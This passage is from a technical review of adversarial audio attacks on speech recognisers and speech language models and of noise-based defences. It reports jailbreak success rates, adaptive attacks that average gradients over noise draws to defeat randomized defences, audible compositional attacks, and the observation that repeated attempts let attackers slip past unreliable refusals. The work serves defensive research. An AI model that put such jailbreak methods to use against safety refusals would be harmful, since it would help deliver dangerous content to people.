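A denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it like any other. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* with a denoiser trained to turn attacked recordings back into clean ones. They placed it in front of a modern recogniser and let the attacker compute gradients through both. The attack ran for 500 steps and could change each sample by up to 0.01, which would allow an SNR as low as 14 dB in the example clip.

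| Defence | Clean speech | True words under attack | Attacker's phrase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 4.8% | 101.4% | 16.4% |
| Noise and denoiser | 4.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Noise and denoiser, both networks tuned against attacks | 5.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Noise and denoiser, only the denoiser tuned | 5.7% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

Noise this quiet gave no protection, and the attacker got more of the target phrase with it than without it. The ready-made denoiser barely helped. Tuning the denoiser on new attacks against the whole system worked, because this trained it to resist an attacker who knew about it. Keeping the recogniser fixed during this training worked best, though it made results on clean speech about one percentage point worse.

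This is a much better result than Olivier and Raj's at a similar loudness, where an untargeted attack ruined every transcript. The comparison somewhat favours the denoiser, because Joshi and colleagues' attacker was trying to insert a phrase, and one who only wanted to spoil the transcript could probably have done more damage. The tests also used only 100 recordings. At a limit of 0.1 per sample, the error rate was back up to 83%.

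The recipe didn't work as well when Wu and colleagues tried it on spoken digits. The tuned denoiser was 90% accurate on clean clips and 41% accurate under a 70-step attack at the 0.002 limit, compared with 1% without tuning. They concluded that AudioPure is the stronger defence, but the ordinary denoiser faced a harder test because the attacker could compute exact gradients through it.

Drawing fresh random noise inside the denoiser seems to hinder an attacker. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, tried to make speech enhancers output a different sentence from the one in the recording. They succeeded with two enhancers that use no randomness: Whisper's transcripts of the output differed from the attacker's sentence by only 20% to 23%, with perturbations at about 13 dB. For a diffusion model that draws new noise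 at each of its 25 steps, the difference was 80%, even though the perturbation was 5 dB louder. With no limit on loudness, the attacker reduced the difference to 47%. The attack ran for 150 steps, and a longer one that averages over more draws of the noise might do better.

### The cost in running time

Sixteen noisy copies usually fit on a graphics card at once, so voting needn't make the user wait much longer, although it takes 16 times as much computation. ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, and Olivier and Raj consider more than 50 impractical.

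A diffusion model runs its steps one after another, so each step adds delay. Wu and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds to classify a one-second clip without AudioPure, 0.55 seconds with one step and 1.02 seconds with the default three, which is slightly too slow to keep up with someone talking. Bai and colleagues got much faster times on the same type of graphics card. Their figures imply about 0.4 seconds for the five-second example clip with one step of AudioPure, including the speaker check, compared with 0.035 seconds if they added the noise and left it in. On a cheaper card, Kühne and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds to purify a sentence of six or seven seconds with one step and 4.8 seconds with five, on top of the 2.2 seconds that DeepSpeech took to transcribe it.

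## Does noise protect speech language models from jailbreaks?

Random noise stops most jailbreaks that an attacker computes without accounting for it, but most of them work again once the attacker does. It does very little to stop harmful requests that any listener could hear. In one respect, a jailbreak is easier to stop than an attack on a speech recogniser, because the defender doesn't need an accurate transcript. The attack fails if the noise makes the model refuse, or misunderstand the question and talk about something else.

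### Attacks that did not expect the noise

Peri and colleagues built four speech language models by connecting a speech encoder to either Flan-T5-XL or Mistral-7B, both open language models, and trained all four to refuse harmful requests. Fifteen people read out 180 harmful questions, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant to the question. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, judged the answers. Its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on 100 answers, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 80%.

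They ran PGD for up to 100 steps on the questions that each model had originally answered safely. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation but stopped as soon as the model gave an unsafe, relevant answer. The perturbations were extremely quiet, with average SNRs of 62 to 68 dB. They then added white noise to the attacked recordings at four SNRs. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked.

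| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no training on transcription | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral, extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The few remaining successes may have little to do with the attack. With noise at 30 dB and no adversarial perturbation, these models gave unsafe answers to 0.6% to 7.3% of the recordings, counting a recording if any of three tries produced an unsafe answer.

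Surprisingly little noise was enough. For the five-second example clip, 60 dB means σ = 0.00005, or less than two steps on the 16-bit scale. The perturbations were even quieter, and the attack had stopped at the first success, so they had almost no margin.

Removing some of a perturbation's frequencies can also break this kind of attack. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations that jailbroke Qwen2-Audio 77% of the time. When they divided the perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed the top one, the success rate fell to 5%. Turning down the whole perturbation to remove a similar amount of energy hardly affected the attack. The attack therefore depended much more on the whole pattern than on its exact loudness, which fits the earlier argument that direction matters.

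Noise protects some models better than others. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested noise at σ = 0.01 on four open models with 520 harmful requests. One attack added a perturbation to the whole recording, and another appended a burst of computed sound to the end.

| Model | Added perturbation | With noise | Appended burst | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.8% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 3.7% |
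| LLaMA-Omni | 79.0% | 54.6% | 78.1% | 54.8% |
| Lyra-Base | 83.8% | 16.2% | 23.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.4% | 5.2% | 26.4% | 1.4% |

More than half the requests still got through on LLaMA-Omni, even though the attacker knew nothing about the noise. Smoothing the waveform or lowering its sample rate did no better on that model. One possible reason is that these attacks had more margin than those of Peri and colleagues. The added perturbation could change each sample by up to 0.03, three times the noise level, and the attacker optimised the appended burst until its loss was very low. This doesn't explain why LLaMA-Omni differs from the other three models, but Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, also found it easier to attack than Qwen2-Audio. Their attack succeeded 92% of the time on LLaMA-Omni, compared with 79% on Qwen2-Audio, and needed fewer steps.

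### Attacks that did expect it

Peri and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on one of their models, the Flan-T5 version trained on transcription, defended by noise at 24 dB. The attack succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the static attack and 90.9% with no defence. The perturbation's average SNR was 10 dB instead of 60 dB, so it had about 300 times the amplitude and was plainly audible.

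Peri and colleagues fairly conclude that noise gives "some degree of robustness", but an attacker could probably achieve more than 68.2%. The attack stopped after 100 steps, and they point out that someone with more time might do better. They made the steps ten times larger but don't mention averaging gradients over several noise draws.

The loudness required may be overstated as well. A 10 dB perturbation has five times the amplitude of 24 dB noise, whereas Olivier and Raj's targeted attacks on DeepSpeech 2 succeeded with perturbations about as loud as the noise. This attack did not favour quiet perturbations, so a more careful search could probably find a quieter one that works.

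On the other hand, the 68.2% may overstate how reliably each recording works. If the attack stopped at the first unsafe answer, as the static version did, some recordings may have succeeded only because of one lucky noise draw. They might fail if played again, but repeated attempts are particularly useful for a jailbreak because the attacker needs to get the dangerous information only once.

The only other adaptive test of noise here gave a worse result for the defender. Jin and colleagues optimised the appended burst on LLaMA-Omni with each of several defences in place. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against noise at σ = 0.01, compared with 78% against the undefended model. Optimising against some of the simpler defences, such as smoothing, made the attack stronger than the original. They suggest that these defences act like variety in training data and make the attack more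 robust. This would also explain why including random noise improved the loudspeaker attack in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*.

Chen and colleagues found that removing part of a finished perturbation nearly always ruined it, but an attacker who prepared for the loss could find another that didn't need the missing part. When they recomputed their perturbation using only a random half of its time-frequency cells, it worked 86% of the time on average. This test used only 20 requests, and the attack did much worse when they restricted it to one or two frequency bands.

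### What the noise costs

Peri and colleagues say the noise has a "minimal impact" on how useful the models are. They measured this with 100 harmless questions in synthetic speech, and the table gives the number of helpful answers.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral, extra safety training on text | 81 | 73 | 69 |

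At 30 dB the models gave 8 to 12 fewer helpful answers per 100 questions, which seems more than minimal. For the Flan-T5 model, that was a drop of more than a quarter. With only 100 questions, chance could explain any one of these drops, but helpfulness fell in all six comparisons.

The 60 dB column is odd, because noise that quiet should hardly affect a model's understanding of speech. Yet it reduced the number of helpful answers nearly as much as noise with more than 30 times the amplitude. Perhaps the models' answers, or the judge's ratings, vary from run to run. Running the same questions twice without noise would have shown how much. Peri and colleagues don't report helpfulness at 24 dB, the level they used in the adaptive test, so they measured the protection and the loss of helpfulness at different noise levels.

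Djanibekov and colleagues criticise the noise defence for its effect on ordinary use, and their results on Qwen2-Audio look much worse.

| Noise amplitude | Static attacks blocked | Word error rate, clean audiobooks | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.6% | 6.77 |
| 0.02 | 97.6% | 7.3% | 5.96 |
| 0.06 | 98.6% | 15.6% | 5.47 |
| 0.10 | 95.9% | 27.9% | 5.25 |

However, they used far more noise than these attacks required. The quietest setting already blocked nearly all of them, and tripling the amplitude gained only one percentage point. Quieter noise would probably have protected the model about as well with fewer transcription errors. (They also identified blocked attacks by looking for particular phrases in the answers. An answer that made no sense could therefore count as safe, which may flatter the louder settings.)

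Jin and colleagues found that noise at σ = 0.01 raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 12.1% and lowered the quality of its answers from 6.25 to 5.65 out of 10. The newer Qwen2.5-Omni scored 7.26 for quality without noise and 7.27 with it. This agrees with evidence from recognisers that newer models often tolerate noise better, although Lyra-Base also kept its score and LLaMA-Omni lost about 0.3 points.

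### Can noise itself make a model less safe?

A defence that disturbs the input could also disturb the model's decision to refuse. Peri and colleagues found what looks like a clear case of this in SpeechGPT, a public speech language model. They added only random noise to 158 recordings that SpeechGPT had originally handled safely. The model then gave an unsafe answer in at least one of three tries for 20.3% of the recordings at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB.

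These figures depend heavily on the three tries. If the tries were independent, 22.2% over three tries is about 8% per try. Loud and quiet noise also worked equally well, which suggests that the noise mostly gave an unreliable model more chances to fail. Some of the 158 questions were probably borderline cases that SpeechGPT happened to answer safely the first time. Without three runs on the unaltered recordings, it is hard to separate the effect of the noise from the effect of asking again.

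The same way of counting affects another of the paper's results. Perturbations transferred from two of the researchers' own models succeeded on SpeechGPT 6.3% and 10.4% of the time, so the paper describes them as less effective than random noise. But if those attacks had one try per recording, as seems likely, they were about as effective as a single try with random noise.

Later results are mixed. Djanibekov and colleagues got no unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni when they added random noise with an amplitude of 0.1 to harmful questions. Feng and colleagues tried several randomly altered versions of each recording and counted a harmful request as successful if any version got an unsafe answer, which raised the success rate from 7.1% to 22.3%. The alterations included noise, echo, compression, added silence and changes in speed and pitch, so the effect of noise alone is unknown.

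The clearest sign that noise can do harm comes from Jin and colleagues' tests on Lyra-Base. One attack gives the model written examples of harmful requests being answered, followed by a spoken request. Noise at σ = 0.01 raised the attack's success rate from 42.7% to 55.2%, which is about 65 more of the 520 requests. The noise affected only the speech, so perhaps the model relied more on the written examples when the speech was less clear. With noise, the same attack succeeded very slightly less often on two of the other three models and equally often on the third.

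*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) added noise inside a text language model instead of to a recording. For Yi 1.5 6B Chat, the average jailbreak rate over 12 trials rose from 30% to about 35%. This shows that noise can weaken refusals, but noise inside a model may have quite different effects from noise that a speech encoder has already processed.

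So noise probably doesn't weaken refusals much in a model that refuses firmly. In a less reliable model, noise gives each attempt a new chance of getting past the refusal, so even someone with no technical skill can benefit from repeating a question. Defenders should therefore test each harmful question many times with the noise on before deploying the defence.

### How newer defences compare

Some researchers use a different form of randomness, as in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026). Other defences don't use randomness. Djanibekov and colleagues replace some of the model's internal signals, and Jin and colleagues add a fixed pattern to every recording. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) train the model on attacked recordings.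 The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Model | Without the defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 24 dB | Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 2.5% | 68.2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 54.8% | Over 70% |
| Fixed pattern (ALMGuard) | LLaMA-Omni | 78.1% | 2.9% | About 66% |
| Replaced signals (SPIRIT) | Qwen2-Audio | 79.5% | 1% to 4% | Not tested |
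| Training on attacks | Flan-T5 | 51.5% | – | 28.8% |

SPIRIT's method, activation patching, finds the neurons whose outputs change most when an attacker perturbs the recording. It then replaces those outputs with the ones the model produces for a clean version of the same recording. Replacing the outputs of 5% of the language model's neurons blocked 96% of static attacks, and replacing 20% blocked 99%.

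A defender doesn't have the clean version of an attacked recording, so Djanibekov and colleagues propose approximating it with a noise-removal program. They did this when measuring performance on ordinary recordings. With 5% of outputs replaced, the word error rate was 3.2% and chat quality didn't fall. But in the attack tests they used the real clean recordings, to which the model already responded safely. The program alone blocked 99% of static attacks, so the full system would probably have done well against them too. An attacker could try to compute a perturbation that still works after noise removal, and nobody has shown how well the system would block it. The system also needs three runs of the model for each answer.

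ALMGuard uses an attacker's method for defence. Jin and colleagues computed one pattern that makes the model more likely to begin with a refusal, then added it to the spectrogram of every recording. They mostly limited the pattern to frequency bands that affect refusals more than transcription. On Qwen2-Audio, the pattern raised the word error rate by 1.9 points, compared with 5.3 for noise. On Qwen2.5-Omni, they had to use every band, and answer quality fell from 7.26 to 6.02, whereas noise caused no loss.

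ALMGuard, which adds a fixed pattern to the input, protected LLaMA-Omni from static attacks far better than noise did. But when the attacker accounted for the pattern when calculating the attack, the success rate rose from 2.9% to within 12 percentage points of the undefended rate. Because the pattern is fixed, an attacker who has a copy can add it at every step of the calculation, with no randomness to average out.

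Training on attacks is the only one of these defences whose main test used an adaptive attack. Alexos and colleagues alternated between teaching a model to refuse attacked versions of harmful questions and teaching it to answer ordinary questions. They used four hours of harmful speech and 150 hours of harmless speech. The defence is in the model's weights, so a white-box attack on the trained model automatically accounts for it.

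After 50 attack steps, the larger of the two models gave safe answers to 71.2% of harmful questions, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training. The smaller model gave safe answers to 33.3% at best, compared with 7.6%. More steps would probably not have changed the comparison much, since the attacks on most of the models levelled off by about 100 steps.

This result looks better than the adaptive result for noise, and the larger model is very similar in design to Peri and colleagues' Flan-T5 models. But the attack seems to have been weaker, since it succeeded against ordinary safety training only about half the time. Relative to the success rate without each defence, training on attacks reduced successes by 44% and noise reduced them by 25%.

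The test was also small, with 66 questions, and the automatic judge flagged only 65% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe. If it missed the same share here and flagged no safe answers, the true rates of unsafe answers would be about 44% with the defence and 79% with ordinary safety training. Alexos and colleagues measured safety and relevance only on harmful questions, so the model may also have become more likely to refuse harmless ones. But the defence doesn't add noise to every user's recording, and it takes no extra computation after training.

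### Harm that anyone can hear

The defender chooses a noise level that leaves speech intelligible, so the noise does not block an attack that relies on the meaning of the words.

Jin and colleagues tested this with 145 harmful requests reworded to be persuasive and read aloud by a synthetic voice. Averaged over the four models, the requests succeeded 41.2% of the time without noise and 42.9% with it. ALMGuard's pattern lowered the rate only slightly, to 36.0%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate rose from 77.9% without noise to 83.5% with it, a difference of eight requests that could easily be chance.

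Harm can also come from how sounds combine. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SACRED-Bench, a benchmark of recordings in which everything is audible. Some overlap harmful speech with harmless speech, some put harmless speech over disturbing background sounds, and some contain a conversation about something dangerous. Each conversation is paired with a harmless-looking written question about what the speakers discussed. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the model's weights.

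| Model | Overlapping speech | Background sounds | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 100% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 89% | 64% |

These success rates measure two kinds of failure. For conversations, an attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer. For the other two, it succeeds when the model fails to recognise harmful content, for example by agreeing that a recording is suitable for a young child. This second kind of failure matters for a service that screens audio, but it doesn't give anyone dangerous instructions.

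Yang and colleagues didn't test noise as a defence, but their attack doesn't depend on a delicate pattern that noise could break. Noise might even help the attacker. In the overlapping recordings, the harmful voice is usually 8 dB quieter than the harmless one, so noise would cover it first, and a model that can't recognise the harmful words is less likely to refuse.

Stopping these attacks requires a defence that evaluates the content. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model, SALMONN-Guard, to check the recording and the written question before the main model answers. It reduced the attacks' overall success rate to 11.3%, compared with 66.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. Its training examples came from the same three types of attack, but it also did well on two others.

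An option that needs fewer resources is to tell the model in writing to watch for harmful requests. In Feng and colleagues' tests, such an instruction reduced the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 28.0% to 7.7%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused from 17% to 46%.

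## Does a different kind of randomness work better than white noise?

Some alternatives reduce accuracy on ordinary speech less than white noise does, but there is little evidence that their randomness is better at stopping an attacker who prepares for it. The best results come from a model trained with noise but run without it. Researchers have also matched the noise to human hearing, added it at a later stage of processing, and varied how the computer rounds its numbers.

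### Why white noise may be wasteful

White noise does the most harm to weak, high-frequency speech sounds. At σ = 0.01, the example clip has an overall SNR of 14 dB. If 98% of the speech energy is below 4,000 Hz, the SNR is about 17 dB in the lower half of the spectrum and 0 dB in the upper half, where the noise is as loud as the speech. Much of the damage to ordinary transcription probably happens there.

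An attacker who relies on masking puts most of the perturbation where the speech is loud, which is also where white noise affects the model's response least. A defender might therefore do better by adding more noise where the speech is loud and less where it is quiet.

Shaping noise by frequency only works if the defender knows which frequencies the perturbation occupies, and noise shaped for one attack may miss another. Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022), in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, compared 100 recordings before and after an untargeted PGD attack and found that the perturbations were strongest at low frequencies. But nearly all the jailbreaks that Chen and colleagues studied failed without the highest of eight frequency bands.

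### Noise shaped to human hearing

Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, based their noise on the masking threshold, which attacks like the one by Qin and colleagues use to hide a perturbation. The defence splits the recording into short overlapping frames, calculates the threshold θ at each frequency, and increases the amplitude there by a random amount:

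added amplitude ~ N(3kθ, (kθ)²)

The constant k sets the overall loudness. The mean is three standard deviations above zero, so the added amount is almost never negative. This also makes the squared mean nine times the variance, so about 90% of the added energy is the same every time and the defence is closer to a fixed filter than its name suggests.

Mendes and Hogan tested it on Google's Lingvo recogniser against the masking attack by Qin and colleagues. The table gives word error rates. A high rate in the last column is good for the defender.

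| Defence | Clean speech | True words under attack | Attacker's phrase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 6.4% | 14.6% | 132.4% |
| Rounding every sample to a multiple of 256 | 4.9% | 10.0% | 134.6% |
| Noise shaped to hearing | 3.1% | 19.4% | 135.3% |

All three defences removed the attacker's phrase. The shaped noise did the least harm to clean speech but recovered the fewest of the speaker's words. The comparison doesn't include white noise, so it can't show whether the shaping helped. Unexpectedly, over a wide range of quieter noise levels, the recogniser returned no transcript at all for attacked recordings, which stops the attacker but doesn't help the speaker.

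These attacks were static. Mendes and Hogan expected the randomness to make their defence harder to beat than MP3 compression or rounding, but left testing it against gradient averaging for future work. An attacker could include the fixed 90% in the calculation and average over the rest. Mendes and Hogan also accepted that an attacker could move the perturbation to parts of the recording where people can hear it, but argued that this would reveal the attack.

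A defender can force attacks into the audible range without using randomness. *Dompteur* (2021) removes sounds that people can't hear and frequencies outside the range of speech before the recogniser processes the recording. Adaptive attacks still succeeded unless the filtering was very aggressive, but listeners could easily tell the attacked files from ordinary ones.

### Noise in the mel spectrogram

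Mehlman and colleagues first convert the recording to a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. They then add Gaussian noise to these values, with more noise in the bands where they had found the perturbations strongest. A vocoder turns the noisy spectrogram back into sound, which the recogniser transcribes.

They trained the recogniser, DeepSpeech 2, further on a mixture of rebuilt and ordinary recordings with white noise added. They compared the defence with ordinary smoothing, which added white noise at 15 dB and averaged the letter probabilities over five runs. The table gives word error rates on 500 recordings under untargeted PGD attacks of two sizes, measured by Euclidean length. In the example clip, attacks of these sizes would have SNRs of about 29 and 19.5 dB.

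| Defence | No attack | Length 0.5 | Length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 57.1% | 87.9% |
| Ordinary smoothing | 15.7% | 30.0% | 70.6% |
| Vocoder only | 14.8% | 63.0% | 84.2% |
| Vocoder and mel noise | 16.0% | 31.0% | 52.4% |

The vocoder alone barely helped, even with the same specially trained recogniser, so most of the gain comes from adding noise at run time rather than from the extra training. Mel noise did much better than ordinary smoothing against the louder attack and slightly worse against the quieter one. Targeted PGD attacks gave a similar pattern. With perturbations at 20 dB, the error rate on the true words was 54.0% with mel noise and 72.9% with smoothing, but at 30 dB it was 29.2% with mel noise and 24.9% with smoothing.

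Mel noise has less of an advantage against the louder attack when the attacker accounts for the noise. When Mehlman and colleagues averaged the gradient over five noise draws, the error rate with mel noise rose from 52.4% to 63.3%. The attack on ordinary smoothing probably already averaged over five draws, because that defence combines five noisy runs and a gradient through it would cover all of them. If so, the fairer comparison is 63.3% for mel noise against 70.6% for ordinary smoothing, which reduces the advantage from 18 points to 7. An attacker with more time could also average over more than five draws.

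The shape of the noise helped or hurt depending on the attack:

| Noise in the mel spectrogram | Attack limited by length (1.5) | Attack limited per sample (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped to match perturbations | 52.4% | 65.6% |
| Equal in every band | 64.0% | 25.8% |

The shape of the noise came from attacks of the first type. Shaping lowered the error rate by about 12 points against those attacks but raised it by 40 points against the other type. An attacker can choose whichever type works better, and in that case equal noise had a slightly lower error rate than shaped noise (64.0% versus 65.6%). So these results don't support shaping the noise to one known attack, though they give some support to adding noise in the mel spectrogram.

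A different vocoder did better still without any mel noise, reducing the error rate under the length-1.5 attack to 39.2%. Adding mel noise left the rate about the same, at 40.5%. This vocoder needs random numbers as part of its input, so the attacker's gradient already changes at every step. Mehlman and colleagues suggest this may be why the extra noise didn't help. The changing gradient might also explain part of the protection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing one random draw and checking that the attack then succeeds. Doing this with the vocoder would help show whether it removes perturbations or just makes the gradient hard to follow.

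### Noise in training but not at run time

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* reports the largest improvement over ordinary smoothing. Kian Shamsaie and Iman Modarressi of People Make Things developed the method, called PALS, and tested it in 2026. They disclose that they used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to help with the code and edit the text. PALS protects a spoken dialogue model similar to Moshi, which can listen and speak at the same time. The microphone is always open, so an attacker can play audio to the model at any moment.

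The model receives sound through a codec, which converts it into 12.5 vectors of 512 numbers each second. The codec then rounds each vector using eight codebooks, or lists of standard vectors, and passes the code numbers to the language model. To have any effect, a perturbation must move a vector far enough to change at least one code number.

During training, PALS adds noise in two places:

- It adds noise to the recording, shaped to the masking threshold as in Mendes and Hogan's defence.
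- It adds noise to the codec's vectors before rounding, with more noise in the directions in which ordinary speech varies among vectors that share a code.

Training then penalises the model if its responses to the noisy and clean codes differ. The deployed model runs without added noise, so there is no extra delay and no loss of accuracy from adding noise to the user's recording.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. A hijack makes the model give a response the attacker chose, and a mute attack keeps it silent. The table gives the hijack results and the word error rates on unattacked conversations, measured with Whisper large-v3.

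| Defence | Noise at run time | Hijacks that succeeded | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| Training with white noise | No | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary smoothing of the input | Yes | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| Training on attacks | No | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| PALS | No | 8.3% | 7.7% |

PALS also reduced the success rate of mute attacks from 88.4% to 11.2%. This helps confirm the hijack results, which relied on an AI judge, because the mute test only measures how long the model stays silent. Training with PALS took about 1.4 times as long as usual, while training on attacks took 3.4 times as long.

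The gain comes from training, since the deployed model has no added randomness for an attacker to average out. The attacker knew the defence, could compute gradients through the model, and had 1,000 steps and five fresh starts. These are strong attacks, but their gradients were approximate. The codec's rounding step has no useful gradient, so the attacker treated the step as if it passed the vectors through unchanged. A better approximation might succeed more often.

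All the attacks also had to be inaudible, but someone jailbreaking their own device can use audible ones. PALS reduced the jailbreak success rate from 76.2% to 9.1%, but audible perturbations would probably succeed more often. Testing progressively louder attacks would show how much louder they need to be to succeed.

The contribution of the noise's shape is less clear. When Shamsaie and Modarressi used equal noise in every direction of the codec's vectors, hijacks rose from 8.3% to 13.6%, still far below the 41.5% for ordinary training with white noise. Leaving out the noise in the recording raised hijacks to 14.9%, and leaving out the penalty for changed responses raised them to 12.7%. Shamsaie and Modarressi conclude that the shaping is the main reason for the improvement, but removing the noise from the recording doesn't test its shape. That would require replacing it with white noise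 and keeping everything else the same.

A separate version of PALS adds noise to the codec's vectors at run time. It takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies, and at a certified radius of 0.5 it could guarantee 47.0% of decisions. The largest radius it could certify was 0.616, because even a unanimous vote shows, with 99.9% confidence, only that at least 99.3% of all possible copies would agree.

By the paper's estimate, 0.616 corresponds to a perturbation 26 dB below the threshold of hearing. That is a twentieth of the amplitude allowed in the main tests, so the certificate covers none of the attacks in the paper. The conversion also relies on an estimate of how much the codec magnifies small changes in the sound. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that a certificate strictly applies only to the quantities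 that receive the noise. Here those are the codec's vectors, not the recording. The low attack success rates were measured on the deployed version, which has no certificate.

Other recent work also suggests that it matters how a model trains on noise. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, tested several speech tokenizers, which convert sound into codes as the codec does here. They connected each one to a small language model that had to interpret spoken commands. StableToken, a tokenizer designed to withstand noise, coped far better with random noise than with attacks, as Parakeet did. With StableToken, the score was 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with Gaussian noise and 35.0 under attack.

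The paper's own tokenizer, ROSETok, was also trained on Gaussian noise, but it had to match the internal signals that Whisper produces for the clean recording. It scored 92.9 with noise and 62.4 under attack. Further training on 2,000 attacked recordings raised the score under attack to 77.9, but this training used the same attack as the test. The attack used gradients from other speech models, so an attacker who targeted ROSETok directly would probably do more damage.

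### Randomness in the arithmetic

Pizarro and colleagues vary the precision of the recogniser's calculations instead of altering the recording. Their method, precision-varying prediction, randomly selects one of three standard number formats each time it transcribes a recording. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. BF16 covers the same range of values as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant digits. Changing the format changes the rounding errors throughout the network, so a perturbation that barely works in one format may fail in another.

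The table gives results for English recognisers trained in FP32. The attacker also used FP32, and without the defence every attack produced the exact target phrase.

| Recogniser | Clean error rate, FP32 | Clean error rate, random format | Carlini-Wagner attacks that still worked | Masking attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61% | 61% |
| Older encoder-decoder | 2.8% | 3.0% | 59% | 52% |
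| Transformer | 2.2% | 2.2% | 69% | 87% |
| Whisper | 2.0% | 2.0% | 56% | 77% |

The defence barely reduces accuracy. The largest drop was in a version of the older recogniser trained in FP16, whose error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. But the protection is weak, even against an attacker who knows nothing about it. More than half the attacks in the table still produced the attacker's exact phrase, and in many of the failures most of the attacker's words still appeared in the transcript. With wav2vec 2.0, the transcripts under the Carlini-Wagner attack differed from the target phrase by only 11%.

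The random choice matches the attacker's format a third of the time, which is part of the problem. For one version of the older recogniser, 98% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks failed in each of the two formats the attacker hadn't used, but all of them worked in the format the attacker had used. When the format was chosen at random, about 36% worked. An attacker who can play such a recording five times has an 87% chance of matching the format at least once.

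An attacker who knows about the defence can do better by minimising the average loss over all three formats. Pizarro and colleagues tried this on three German recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0, and every attack produced the exact phrase after 1,000 steps. The perturbations were only about 1 to 2 dB louder than those made for a single format. In Olivier and Raj's tests on DeepSpeech 2, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.01 forced a much larger increase in loudness, lowering the SNR of a successful targeted attack from 27 dB to 15 dB. The three-format defence's protection against static attacks therefore came almost entirely from the attacker not having prepared for it.

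Because there are only three formats, the attacker can include all of them and be sure that the perturbation works whichever one the defender picks. With Gaussian noise, the attacker can only sample some draws and hope that the perturbation also works on the rest. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that a perturbation that works consistently on a moderate number of random choices will often work on new ones too. The number of possibilities therefore probably matters less than how much each draw changes the model's response. Different rounding changes the response very little, which would explain why it reduces accuracy and hinders the attacker only slightly.

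Pizarro and colleagues got more protection by adding a detector that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token. In the strongest combination, the detector checks all three formats, so an adaptive attacker has to produce the target phrase and keep the uncertainty at normal levels in every format. The attacks still succeeded, but their average SNR, measured over short stretches, fell from 17–19 dB to between −0.5 and 4 dB. At the lower end, the perturbation was about as loud as the speech.

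The detector no longer worked against these attacks. The chance that it rated an attacked recording as more suspicious than a clean one was between 47% and 53%, no better than guessing. Rajaratnam and Kalita had warned in 2018 that adaptive attacks could defeat combinations of weak defences. Here the combination protects the user only if someone is listening and recognises the noise as an attack. The attacker might also succeed with less noise by running more steps, since these attacks ran for a quarter as many as the static ones.

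## How much protection can be proved?

Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change a model's output, regardless of how the attacker computed the perturbation. For speech, that size is tiny. With noise at σ = 0.01, the best guarantee a defender can realistically get for the five-second example clip covers perturbations at least 53 dB quieter than the speech. A typical attack, at 35 dB quieter than the speech, has eight times that amplitude. Louder noise extends the guarantee, but covering that attack on this clip would require noise louder than the speech.

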